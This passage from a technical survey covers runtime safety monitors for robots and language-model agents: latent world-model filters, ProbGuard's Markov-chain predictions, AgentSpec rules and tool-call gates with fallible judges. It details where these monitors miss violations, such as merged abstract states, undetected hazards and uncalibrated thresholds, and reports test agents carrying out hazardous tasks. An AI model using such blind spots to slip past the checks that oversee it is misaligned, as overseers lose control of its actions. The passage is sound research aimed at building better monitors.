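More recordings don't help if the sensors never capture the dangerous quantity. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, distinguish two such problems. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the system is currently violating a safety rule. In a prediction gap, they reveal a violation only once it has happened.

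In the experiment on the estimation gap, a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter whose world model used both a colour camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, the filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

A designer could overlook this problem by checking only how accurately the latent state separates safe from unsafe images. With the colour camera, a simple classifier was right 87% of the time. That sounds respectable, but in a related test of the model's predictions about 90% of the samples were safe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have done as well. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate how much the image $X$ reduces the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$, as a share of the original uncertainty:

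$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the image, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is 0 if the image gives no information about safety and 1 if it removes all the uncertainty. It was 0.22 for the colour camera and 0.80 for the infrared camera.

An infrared camera on every robot would be expensive, so they also tried using one only during training. The encoder received colour images, but the world model had to reproduce both the colour and the infrared images. This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with only a colour camera attached. Colour images contain little information about the temperature, and the share of uncertainty they remove stayed low, at 0.15. But the model apparently got better at predicting the effects of actions. The original model had predicted that lifting the pan would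 cause overheating, while the new one had learned that lifting cools the wax. The new filter still couldn't detect when lifting was necessary, so it usually lifted the pan earlier than the filter with the infrared camera, and at more variable temperatures.

For the prediction gap, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera can't show whether the bottle is full, but it shows spilled rice clearly and scored 0.96 on the same measure, so the measure doesn't detect this problem. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only this camera put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once.

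Kim and colleagues then used these 50 spills to calibrate the filters. For each model, they chose a threshold on the predicted chance of a spill, aiming to let about 12% of spills through.

| | Colour camera | Colour camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filter intervenes if the predicted chance of a spill reaches | 2% | 24% |
| Full bottle poured (miss) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle not poured (false block) | 82% | 40% |

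Calibration gives both filters the same miss rate, even though the one with only the colour camera has much worse information. That filter produces more false blocks. It gave many real spills a low probability, so it has to stop the robot even when the predicted probability of a spill is low.

### When safe and unsafe actions share a cell

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many false blocks a filter must make because it relies on a latent state. They take recorded transitions, each with a latent state, an action and its outcome, and label those that ended badly as hazards. They group transitions with similar latent states and similar actions into cells. A filter that gives one verdict per cell can refuse the hazards in a cell only by refusing all the safe transitions in it too.

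If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard:

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose a robot pushes a ball through a maze, and its recordings fall into four cells.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A: ball in the open | 50 | 0 |
| B: ball entering a passage that is usually clear | 30 | 1 |
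| C: ball passing close to a corner | 15 | 9 |
| D: ball moving fast towards a wall | 5 | 40 |

A filter that accepts no hazard must refuse cells B, C and D. These cells contain 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 50%. Cell B contains 30 of those 50 safe transitions and only one hazard. If the filter may miss one of the 50 hazards, it can accept cell B and refuse only 20 safe transitions.

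A better encoder could also help. If the ball hit a movable block in cell B, an encoder that keeps the block's position might split the cell into one with 28 safe transitions and no hazard, and another with two safe transitions and the hazard. The overlap would then fall to 22% without allowing any misses.

Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it gives one verdict per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. The overlap depends on cell size and would be zero if every transition had its own cell, so it is useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution.

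They compared three designs on a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a block at a random position. The block appears only in the camera image, while the ball's position and velocity come from separate sensors. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The first design trains a safety classifier on the latent state of an existing world model, which the planner also uses to choose the ball's moves. The second, a joint design, adds the safety labels to the training of the world model itself. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, smaller encoder on the safety labels alone. They calibrated all three filters to accept at most about 2% of hazards.

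| | Existing world model | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, but 48% of runs ended in a collision. The separate encoder therefore prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two filters had fewer collisions partly because they stopped the ball so often. A reference filter with access to the true state did best: the planner reached 74% of goals, and 3% of runs had collisions.

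The third row shows that an average guarantee can hide a high miss rate for one kind of hazard. All three filters met their limit of about 2% for missed hazards overall, but the filter on the existing world model missed more than 15% of those caused by the block. To find out why, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The existing world model gave both scenes almost the same latent state, and its filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It refused the action in 484 pairs, wrongly rejecting the safe one each time, and accepted it in the other 116, missing the hazard each time.

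The world model had learned by predicting the next latent state, which it could apparently do well without encoding the block. Training it jointly on the safety labels helped little. The filter then judged both scenes correctly in 10% of the pairs, compared with 86% with the separate encoder. A separate encoder can recover details from the image that the world model discards, but not a temperature that the camera never recorded.

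Refusals also depend on how well the classifier uses the information it receives. A classifier trained on the true state, including the block's position, had all the relevant information but still refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the classifier on the separate encoder. The choice of encoder matters less when the designer tolerates more misses. At a miss rate of 0.2%, the filter on the existing world model refused 67% of safe actions and the one on the separate encoder refused 28%. At a miss rate of 20%, both refused about 4%.

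These results come from one maze and one world model, and two of the three encoders were trained only once. The calibration also used random actions, so the 2% limit is not guaranteed for other hazards that a planner may encounter when it aims for a goal.

A separate encoder learns a particular safety rule and may need retraining if the rule changes. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the user specify the rule with an image of the situation to avoid, such as objects pushed into a certain part of a table. During training, any recorded image can serve as the one to avoid, so the value function learns to handle whatever image it receives. Conformal calibration sets how similar a situation must be to the image to count as a failure. Its guarantee covers this measure of similarity but not errors in the learned value function. The method relies on the world model's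 latent state, so it can't enforce a rule about an object missing from that state.

### Correcting the model by its own mistakes

Disagreement between several networks reveals unreliable predictions only if the networks don't all make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that enters a slippery area and suddenly moves 1.5 times as fast as in any recording. The networks all keep predicting the usual speed, so their disagreement stays below the threshold until the car crashes. A different method, which adapts by checking whether the value function is consistent with its own predictions, also fails because the value function was learned from the same wrong model.

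Cao and Bansal instead measure the error between each predicted latent state and the one that the encoder computes from the next camera image. This error rises immediately in the slippery area. The filter uses recent errors to choose a radius, searches all latent states within that distance of its next prediction, and decides whether to intervene based on the lowest value it finds. The radius is small and interventions are few when predictions are accurate, but the filter intervenes more readily as they get worse.

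The filter adjusts the radius through $\alpha_t$, the share of past errors allowed to exceed it. With the paper's settings, $\alpha_t$ falls by 0.04 after an error larger than the radius and rises by 0.01 after a smaller one, so it stays level on average when one error in five is too large. An upper limit on the radius, calibrated on earlier recordings, keeps the filter from considering absurd situations. The filter is most cautious at the start, when it has no recent errors to use and begins with the largest radius.

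Cao and Bansal's guarantee limits how often the errors exceed the radius, but the limit is loose. With the settings of their simulated robot arm, it is 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and it holds with a probability of 95%. The guarantee also assumes that the run resembles the calibration recordings, which may no longer be true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal state that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

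The experimental results are stronger. In one task, a real robot arm had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, and the team tested the filters on recorded hits and misses. When the filters received outdated camera images, the new one prevented twice as many missed throws as its best competitor. In a simulated task, an arm had to carry a globe past a vase. After a change in conditions, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures but often left the robot stuck. The new filter completed more runs, though it still left more unfinished than a filter without adaptation. It took 40 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 18 for the other filters, which was fast enough for cameras that deliver an image every 67 milliseconds (15 per second).

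The method can respond to a wrong prediction only after the next image reveals it. It also treats all latent states within the radius as possible, although some may describe scenes that could never occur. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) illustrates this second problem with a car whose steering sometimes reverses. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe, because reversing a steering angle of zero changes nothing. But a worst-case search through nearby latent states may find one in which the car has turned towards the obstacle, and the filter then blocks a safe action.

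The Bellman equation averages over possible outcomes, which can hide a rare disaster. If an action leads to a value of 0.5 with 90% probability and −1 with 10% probability, the average is 0.35, so a filter that applied a threshold of 0.3 to the average would allow the action. Seo and Bajcsy therefore search for the worst outcome only among those that are plausible under the world model, and exclude latent states unlike any in the recordings. They use conformal calibration to set the size of this range. On a real robot arm, their method reduced the filter's failure rate from 44% to 13%.

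The plausible outcomes come from the world model's predictions, so they reflect the variation in its recordings. If the recordings include both oily and dry spatulas, the filter can account for an egg that slides unexpectedly fast. A change that never occurred in the recordings, such as the slippery area, may lie outside the range of plausible outcomes.

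## Predicting an agent's violations from a small Markov chain

A monitor can also use a model small enough for a person to read, in which an expert chooses what each state represents, unlike the latent state of a world model. To monitor a household agent, an expert might describe the kitchen by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025; accepted for ASE 2026) learns from recorded runs how such answers change from one step to the next, and uses the result to predict whether a language-model agent will break a safety rule. The model takes little compute to evaluate, but it makes the same prediction for all situations with the same answers.

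### Rules that check one action at a time

ProbGuard builds on a simpler kind of monitor. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing safety rules for agents. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check, and a response. For example, a rule might run before every bank transfer, check whether the recipient is a family member, and ask the user for confirmation if not. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

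In one test, a simulated household agent was told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. It planned five steps, and a rule stopped the last one because the laptop was not on a list of things that may get wet. Without rules, the agent carried out 79% of the hazardous tasks in the worst of ten categories. With rules, it carried out none in any category, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. However, Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test does not show how well rules handle hazards that nobody anticipated.

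The conditions in these rules are abstractions too, and they cause false blocks. In a test with an agent that writes programs, the rules flagged 333 programs, and Wang and colleagues judged 58 of them harmless on inspection. These included all 24 programs flagged for unpacking stored data in an unsafe way. In the example they describe, the data were harmless, but the rule treated every use of the risky function alike. When a language model wrote the rules for household tasks instead of an expert, 95.56% of what they flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards.

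Rules of this kind check one action at a time, as do gates on single tool calls. Wang and Wei motivate ProbGuard with an example where this is not enough. An agent is cooking dinner when the user asks it to fetch a parcel, and it must not be out of the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and leaving the kitchen are each harmless on their own. A rule against leaving while the stove is on would forbid even a short walk to the front porch, and a rule that triggers after 10 minutes would be too late.

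### From recorded runs to a chain

Wang and Wei start with a definition of the unsafe situation:

$$\text{stove on}\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{in kitchen}\ \wedge\ \text{away for at least 10 minutes}.$$

By default, the yes-or-no questions, called predicates, come from this definition. Predicate abstraction replaces each real situation with its list of answers. The list (1, 0, 0) means that the stove is on, the agent is out of the kitchen, and it has been away for less than ten minutes. With $n$ predicates there are at most $2^n$ abstract states, and experts remove those whose answers contradict each other.

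Wang and Wei then record runs of the agent, translate every situation into its abstract state, and count the transitions between states. In their kitchen example, the recordings contain 184 steps that start with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off. The stove is on after 31 of those steps, which gives a transition probability of 16.85%. The transition probabilities define a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

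To allow for possible transitions that the recordings happen to miss, Wang and Wei smooth the counts. If state $i$ occurred $n_i$ times, state $j$ followed it $n_{ij}$ times, and $k_i$ different successors are possible, the estimate is

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$

Suppose a state with three possible successors occurred five times and a violation never followed. Plain counting gives a violation probability of 0%, and smoothing gives 12.5%. If a violation followed all five times, smoothing lowers the estimate from 100% to 75%. Smoothing raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, so it doesn't provide a safety margin. Transitions that experts rule out, such as a crashed car reaching its destination, keep a probability of zero.

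The probability $p(s)$ that the agent stays safe from state $s$ onwards then follows from

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\, p(s'),$$

with $p = 0$ in the unsafe state and $p = 1$ wherever a run has ended safely. If runs never end and the unsafe state remains within reach, the probability of avoiding it forever is zero, so the designer must then limit the prediction to a number of steps.

The monitor intervenes when $p(s)$ falls below a threshold $\theta$, so a higher $\theta$ makes it stricter. It can halt the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning contains the safety rule, the current abstract state, and the risky transition with its probability. The agent decides how to respond to the warning, so ProbGuard enforces the rule only when it halts the agent.

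Wang and Wei present the method as a replacement for handwritten rules, but experts still have to define what is unsafe and which transitions are possible. Adapting ProbGuard took about 200 lines of code for household tasks and about 250 for driving.

### Minute one and minute nine

The three kitchen predicates do not distinguish an agent that has been away for one minute from one that has been away for nine. The answer to "away for at least 10 minutes?" is no in both cases. A model without a predicate for time would also merge these two cases.

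Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of returning in each minute and breaks the rule if it is still away after ten. If it is still away after nine minutes, it has one chance left to return, so the risk of a violation is 70%. If it is still away after one minute, it has nine chances left, and the risk is $0.7^9$, or 4.0%. The table compares the real risks with those predicted by a chain that Wang and Wei's method would learn from an unlimited number of such trips.

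| Minutes away | Violation in the next minute: real | Predicted | Violation on this trip: real | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.9% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.9% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 70% | 0.9% | 70% | 2.8% |

Of the recorded minutes the agent spent away with the stove on, 0.9% ended in a violation. As a prediction for the next minute, this is too high at minute one, when a violation is still impossible, and far too low at minute nine. The 2.8% figure is the share of all trips that ended in a violation, which is correct for an agent that has just left the kitchen and too low from then on.

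With $\theta = 0.9$, a monitor that used the real risks would intervene after four minutes, when the probability of staying safe drops to 88%. The monitor with the merged state estimates this probability at 97% throughout and never intervenes before the violation. More recordings would not help. Adding the predicate "away for at least 5 minutes?" would split the state in two, and the monitor would then intervene at minute five. A separate state for every minute would reproduce the real risks exactly in this example.

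A missing predicate can also cause false blocks. Suppose half of all trips lead to the porch and never take long enough to break the rule, while the other half lead to a shop and break it 30% of the time. The chain predicts a 15% risk for both. With $\theta = 0.9$, the monitor halts an agent fetching a parcel from the porch, even though that trip would not break the rule.

Wang and Wei keep track of time for traffic rules with a deadline. One rule requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds after the light turns green if nothing is in its way. A counter starts at 100, drops by one every tenth of a second, and stops if the car moves. If it runs out, the monitor reports a violation. They combine this counter with the Markov chain, so a car with nine seconds left is in a different state from a car with one second left. The same method would distinguish the minutes in the kitchen example.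 It needs up to 103 copies of every abstract state for this rule, and it still assumes that the car's chance of moving in the next step does not depend on how long it has waited.

Another option is to avoid abstract states. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a predictive monitor that takes the agent's whole history and estimates, by sampling, how likely a given pattern is to occur within the next $k$ steps. Such a monitor could distinguish minute one from minute nine, but it has to generate several possible continuations for each prediction, whereas ProbGuard can look up the probability.

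### What the statistical guarantee covers

If the recordings are numerous enough, Wang and Wei can guarantee that the predicted probability $\hat p$ is close to the true one:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon\bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

They use an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and a failure probability $\delta$ of 5%, which is rather coarse for a monitor. In one of their illustrations, the monitor intervenes because the predicted probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9. With an error of up to 0.1, the true value could be from 0.76 to 0.96, so the intervention might be unnecessary.

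The guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 recordings for the household tasks. For driving, it would require too many recordings, because the car stays in the same abstract state in over 99.9% of steps and some transitions have a probability below one in 100,000. The bound must allow for tiny errors in these probabilities to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 million, and the number of samples increases with the square of this factor. Wang and Wei therefore use plain counts without smoothing for driving. This requires 185 to 1,016 recordings, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only the one property the monitor checks, and the model assigns zero probability to every transition missing from the recordings.

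Wang and Wei used 30 recordings per scenario or task in their experiments, so none of the chains they tested comes with either guarantee. They acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data.

Even with enough recordings, $p$ is the probability in an ideal Markov chain over the chosen states. In the kitchen example, the guarantee would confirm that 2.8% is accurate for the merged state. The guarantee does not cover the choice of predicates, and it assumes that the next state depends only on the current abstract state. But a language model's next action can depend on anything in its conversation so far, including an instruction from an hour ago that no predicate records.

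The agent may also change, but the chain is built from recordings made before deployment and stays fixed while the monitor runs. If a developer replaces the language model or rewrites its instructions, the counts still describe the old agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) points to a system called AgentGuard, which learns its model of the agent during operation. This would let the probabilities follow a change, but only after the new behaviour has occurred often enough to affect the counts. ProbGuard is the only probabilistic monitor among the 38 studies in the paper's systematic review, so there are few similar systems to compare it with.

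### Warnings before a traffic violation

Wang and Wei first tested ProbGuard in simulation on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten logic and contains no language model. ProbGuard can monitor the car regardless of what controls it, because the method needs only a sequence of states. In seven scenarios that end in a violation, they measured how long before the violation the monitor raised an alarm. They also measured how often it raised an alarm on safe drives in six other kinds of scenario.

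For comparison, they ran REDriver, an earlier monitor that calculates how far quantities such as speed and distance are from breaking a rule. The table gives average warning times in seconds.

| Scenario | ProbGuard, $\theta$ = 0.3 | ProbGuard, $\theta$ = 0.5 | ProbGuard, $\theta$ = 0.7 | REDriver, strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
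| Collision, left turn | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Red light, second | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light, third | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Collision, second | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive. The lowest threshold raised no false alarms and gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. In one of these, the warning time averaged 0.01 seconds, so the warning would arrive too late because the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to compute a prediction.

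The left turn shows why the threshold has such a strong effect. When the car was moving slowly and the road ahead was clear, the chain predicted a 47.15% risk of collision. When another vehicle with priority was ahead, it predicted 56.78%. The probability of staying safe is therefore about 0.53 in the first state and 0.43 in the second. A threshold of 0.7 on this probability triggers an alarm in both states, 0.5 in the second only, and 0.3 in neither.

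Wang and Wei present these figures as well calibrated, but a 47% risk of collision on a clear road would be implausibly high in ordinary traffic. The figure probably reflects how often this scenario, which they call a stress test, ended in a crash. A chain learned from such recordings could easily overestimate the risk on a normal drive. Wang and Wei attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and less to estimation errors.

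With no false alarms, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, equally early in two, and later in three. REDriver's false alarm rate is missing, so the comparison does not show which monitor is better. The experiment also did not test whether a car that reacted to the warnings would have avoided the violation.

### Halting the agent or warning it

In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, controlled a simulated household agent. Wang and Wei varied the threshold and the response. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their results, compare each setting with the unmonitored agent.

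| Response | $\theta$ | Unsafe | Completed | Fewer unsafe runs | Fewer completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

A monitor that halted runs at random would reduce unsafe and completed runs by the same percentage. Halting at $\theta = 0.9$ reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but it also reduced completed tasks by 82%, so much of the safety gain came from halting nearly every run. At $\theta = 0.7$ the monitor distinguished somewhat better between good and bad runs, though it still prevented two thirds of the completions.

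The warning worked much better, reducing unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while preserving 80.4% of the completions that the agent achieved without a monitor. It beat halting at $\theta = 0.5$ on both measures. A false alarm does little harm if the agent can read the warning, adjust its plan and carry on. However, the result depends on how well the language model responds to warnings, and an agent that ignored them would gain no protection.

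The test also favoured the monitor because Wang and Wei learned a separate chain for each task from 30 runs of that task. A household agent that receives a new kind of request has no such runs to learn from, and the experiment does not show whether a chain learned from other tasks would still be useful. In their direct comparison with AgentSpec, Wang and Wei report that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, but they do not report unsafe runs for both monitors on the same tasks.

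Solving the chain again for each decision took 430 milliseconds, so Wang and Wei calculate the probability for every abstract state in advance and store the results. This reduced the delay to 13 milliseconds with 8 states, 28 with 16, and just under 50 with 32. These delays are negligible for a language model that may take seconds to choose an action. But 32 states correspond to only five predicates, and each further predicate can double the number of states. Wang and Wei varied the number of states to measure the delay and did not test whether additional predicates make the predictions more accurate.

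### Removing variables and learning ranges

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model lacks some of the relevant variables. Its monitors watch simulations of an aircraft approaching a runway that vehicles are crossing, two robots that must not collide, and a game of Snakes and Ladders. None of the simulations includes a language model.

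Skurka and colleagues' method differs from ProbGuard in two ways. First, like the shields for TaxiNet, the monitor must infer the state from a series of noisy reports, which makes the Markov chain a hidden Markov model. Second, each transition probability is a range instead of a single number. The TaxiNet shields also use ranges, but those are fixed before the shield is built, whereas Skurka and colleagues learn theirs from simulated runs and keep narrowing them. The monitor reports the highest risk for any chain within the ranges.

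Each range starts out very wide and shrinks as data come in. Suppose the starting range is 1% to 99% and counts as much as five observations. If a violation followed 2 of 20 visits to a state, the new range is 8% to 28%. ProbGuard's smoothing would instead give a single figure, about 14% if the state has two possible successors. After 200 violations in 2,000 visits, the range is 10.0% to 10.2%, much narrower than a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 11%. Skurka and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, their monitor never gives a lower risk than an ideal monitor that receives the same reports and knows the true probabilities. The update rule ensures that the ranges contain the true probabilities only in the limit of unlimited data.

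In practice the ranges helped. In one version of the task with two robots, a monitor with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, while the monitor with ranges almost always overestimated it. The difference was largest in an example designed to include situations that rarely occur in the data, where the single probabilities were sometimes far too low and the ranges stayed wide. Methods that predict the risk directly from the reports, without a Markov model, were less accurate with the same amount of data.

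Generating more ordinary runs would add little data about rare situations, so after each round the method calculates the lowest and highest risk compatible with the ranges for a number of test sequences. Where the two are far apart, it starts new simulations from the states involved, and it stops when the average gap is small enough. In one task, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states, but it made little difference on a small version of the airport task. The simulator must be able to start from any chosen state, which is easier to provide for two robots on a grid than for an agent that answers emails.

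The extra caution also makes estimation and learning slower. On the two-robot model, which has 2,161 states, an estimate took 20 milliseconds with ranges and 1.8 with single probabilities, and learning took 110 seconds instead of 9. On an airport model with 10,760 states, all the monitors were far from the ideal one, and learning on a model twice that size did not finish within 12 hours.

Skurka and colleagues also withheld some variables from the learner to test how much the choice of variables matters. Their proof that the ranges converge to the true probabilities then no longer applies. On the reduced versions of the small airport task and the task with two robots, the monitor with ranges still overestimated the risk, so it missed fewer dangerous situations than the ideal monitor. On the reduced version of Snakes and Ladders, it underestimated the risk for many sequences and missed more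 dangerous situations than the ideal monitor at some alarm thresholds. The monitor with single probabilities underestimated the risk even more often.

Ranges account for uncertainty from too few observations of a state, but not for error from treating different situations as the same state. If Skurka and colleagues' method were applied to the kitchen example with the original three predicates, its range for the risk of a trip would narrow towards 2.8%, and the monitor would report that figure even at minute nine.

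## Gates on an agent's tool calls with a fallible judge

ProbGuard's predicates, such as "the stove is on", have answers that a program can look up. Some rules for software agents depend on what a text means. To apply them, a gate needs a judge, usually another language model, that is sometimes wrong. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, Shawn Ray studies both kinds of rule using an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for its user. The assistant has three rules:

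- It never emails personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It never transfers more than a fixed total to any recipient in one day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

### Rules that need only a counter or a flag

The gate enforces the daily cap by keeping a counter for each recipient and day. Suppose the cap is €500 and the assistant has already sent Anna €300 today. If it proposes to send her another €250, the total would be €550, so the gate blocks the transfer and leaves the counter at 300. It would allow a transfer of €200. A trusted clock has to supply the date. Each new day gets new counters, so the gate never resets one. The revocation rule needs only one flag, which changes when the user revokes access.

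These checks make no errors if the gate's inputs are correct, but the model behind them can still leave something out. If Anna has two accounts and the gate counts by account, she can receive €1,000 in a day.

Simple records of this kind cover many practical rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a gate that checks tool calls against formally verified rules. In its tests, the gate stopped 268 calls that acted on something the customer did not own. It stopped another 411 that came too early, mostly before the agent had authenticated the customer or read the relevant record.

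A counter cannot determine whether an email contains personal data. "The lady at number 12 is recovering well from her operation" contains no name, but it reveals a patient's health to anyone who knows the street. The judge therefore gives each email a risk score between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks any email whose score reaches a threshold. Even a good judge will give some harmless emails higher scores than some that break the rule.

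### Deciding before the money moves

A gate cannot enforce some rules even with a perfect judge, because it must decide before an action takes effect and cannot undo it afterwards. Ray proves that if a gate enforces a rule and never interferes with a run that obeys it, the rule must be a safety property. The gate also needs enough memory to recognise each violation just before it happens, and a gate with too few counters may not have it. The result in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) covered monitors that can only halt a program.

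The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", like "the drone eventually reaches its destination", is not a safety property. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the assistant has broken the rule and the money is gone. If the gate blocks the payment, it may have interfered with a run in which the confirmation would have come.

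The general proof uses the same idea. If a rule is not a safety property, there is a forbidden run whose every finite prefix can be continued into a permitted run. A gate that never interferes with permitted runs must therefore allow every step of the forbidden run.

A designer can often find a stricter rule that a gate can enforce. "No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" is a safety property, and it limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment. But the gate also blocks payments that would have been confirmed a little later.

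The alternative is a monitor that can hold an action back. *Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) describes monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can keep a payment in a buffer and release it when the confirmation arrives. If no confirmation arrives, the payment is never made and the rule is not broken.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove that edit automata can enforce infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when, at infinitely many points, the run so far satisfies it. The payment rule is an infinite renewal property because a run obeys it exactly when the assistant keeps returning to a state with no unconfirmed payments.

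A monitor can hold a payment back until the user confirms it, but not until the recipient confirms that the money arrived, because the recipient cannot confirm a payment that was never sent. Khoury and Hallé (2018) discuss this limit in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, using an example from Ligatti and colleagues in which a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. They therefore treat the power of edit automata as an upper bound on what real monitors can enforce. Many of an agent's tool calls resemble the email, because the agent needs the result before it can continue.

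### Checking the rules themselves

A company may combine dozens of rules, and a mistake in one may keep it from ever blocking anything. Ray proves that no program can always tell in advance whether a rule has this flaw if the rule may use two counters that go up and down and that the gate can test for zero.

Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. A rule could therefore run one step of a program each time the agent acts, and count as broken when the program finishes. Such a rule blocks an action if and only if the program eventually finishes, which no algorithm can determine for every program. A gate could still enforce the rule, because it only has to run one step per action.

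The problem becomes solvable if counters never go down, the gate compares them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's counter affects only that recipient. With a cap of €500, the analysis can treat all totals above 500 as the same, because none of them will ever fall back below the cap. It also needs to cover only one recipient, because the same rule applies to each recipient separately. This leaves a finite, though possibly very large, number of cases for a computer to search.

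Both steps are abstractions that lose no relevant information, so the answer is exact. The daily cap and the revocation rule fall within this restricted class, but a cap on payments minus refunds does not, because a refund would lower the counter.

### What a judge's errors cost

The designer has to choose a threshold for the judge's score on the rule about personal data. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 emails, of which 50 break the rule, and the judge sorts them into four levels of risk.

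| Score | Unsafe | Safe | Misses if the gate blocks this level and above | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 25 | 19 | 25 (50%) | 19 (2%) |
| High | 15 | 76 | 10 (20%) | 95 (10%) |
| Medium | 7 | 190 | 3 (6%) | 285 (30%) |
| Low | 3 | 665 | 0 (0%) | 950 (100%) |

For each unsafe email it catches, the gate blocks 0.8 safe emails at the very high score level, 5 at the high level, 27 at the medium level and 222 at the low level. The gate should therefore start with the very high scores and work downwards, because any other order would block more safe emails for the same number of catches.

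If the designer accepts a miss rate of 10%, the gate can block every email scored high or above and a random five-sevenths of those scored medium. It then misses 5 unsafe emails and blocks about 231 safe ones.

In general, let $\varphi(s)$ be the probability that the gate blocks an action with score $s$. The lowest possible rate of false blocks for a miss rate of at most $\beta$ is

$$\text{roc}(\beta)=\min_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\varphi(s)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}[1-\varphi(s)]\le\beta.$$

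The procedure from the example is the solution, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. The gate ranks scores by how much more common they are among unsafe actions than among safe ones, and blocks actions with the highest-ranked scores first. The resulting curve is a frontier that no other way of using the same scores can get below.

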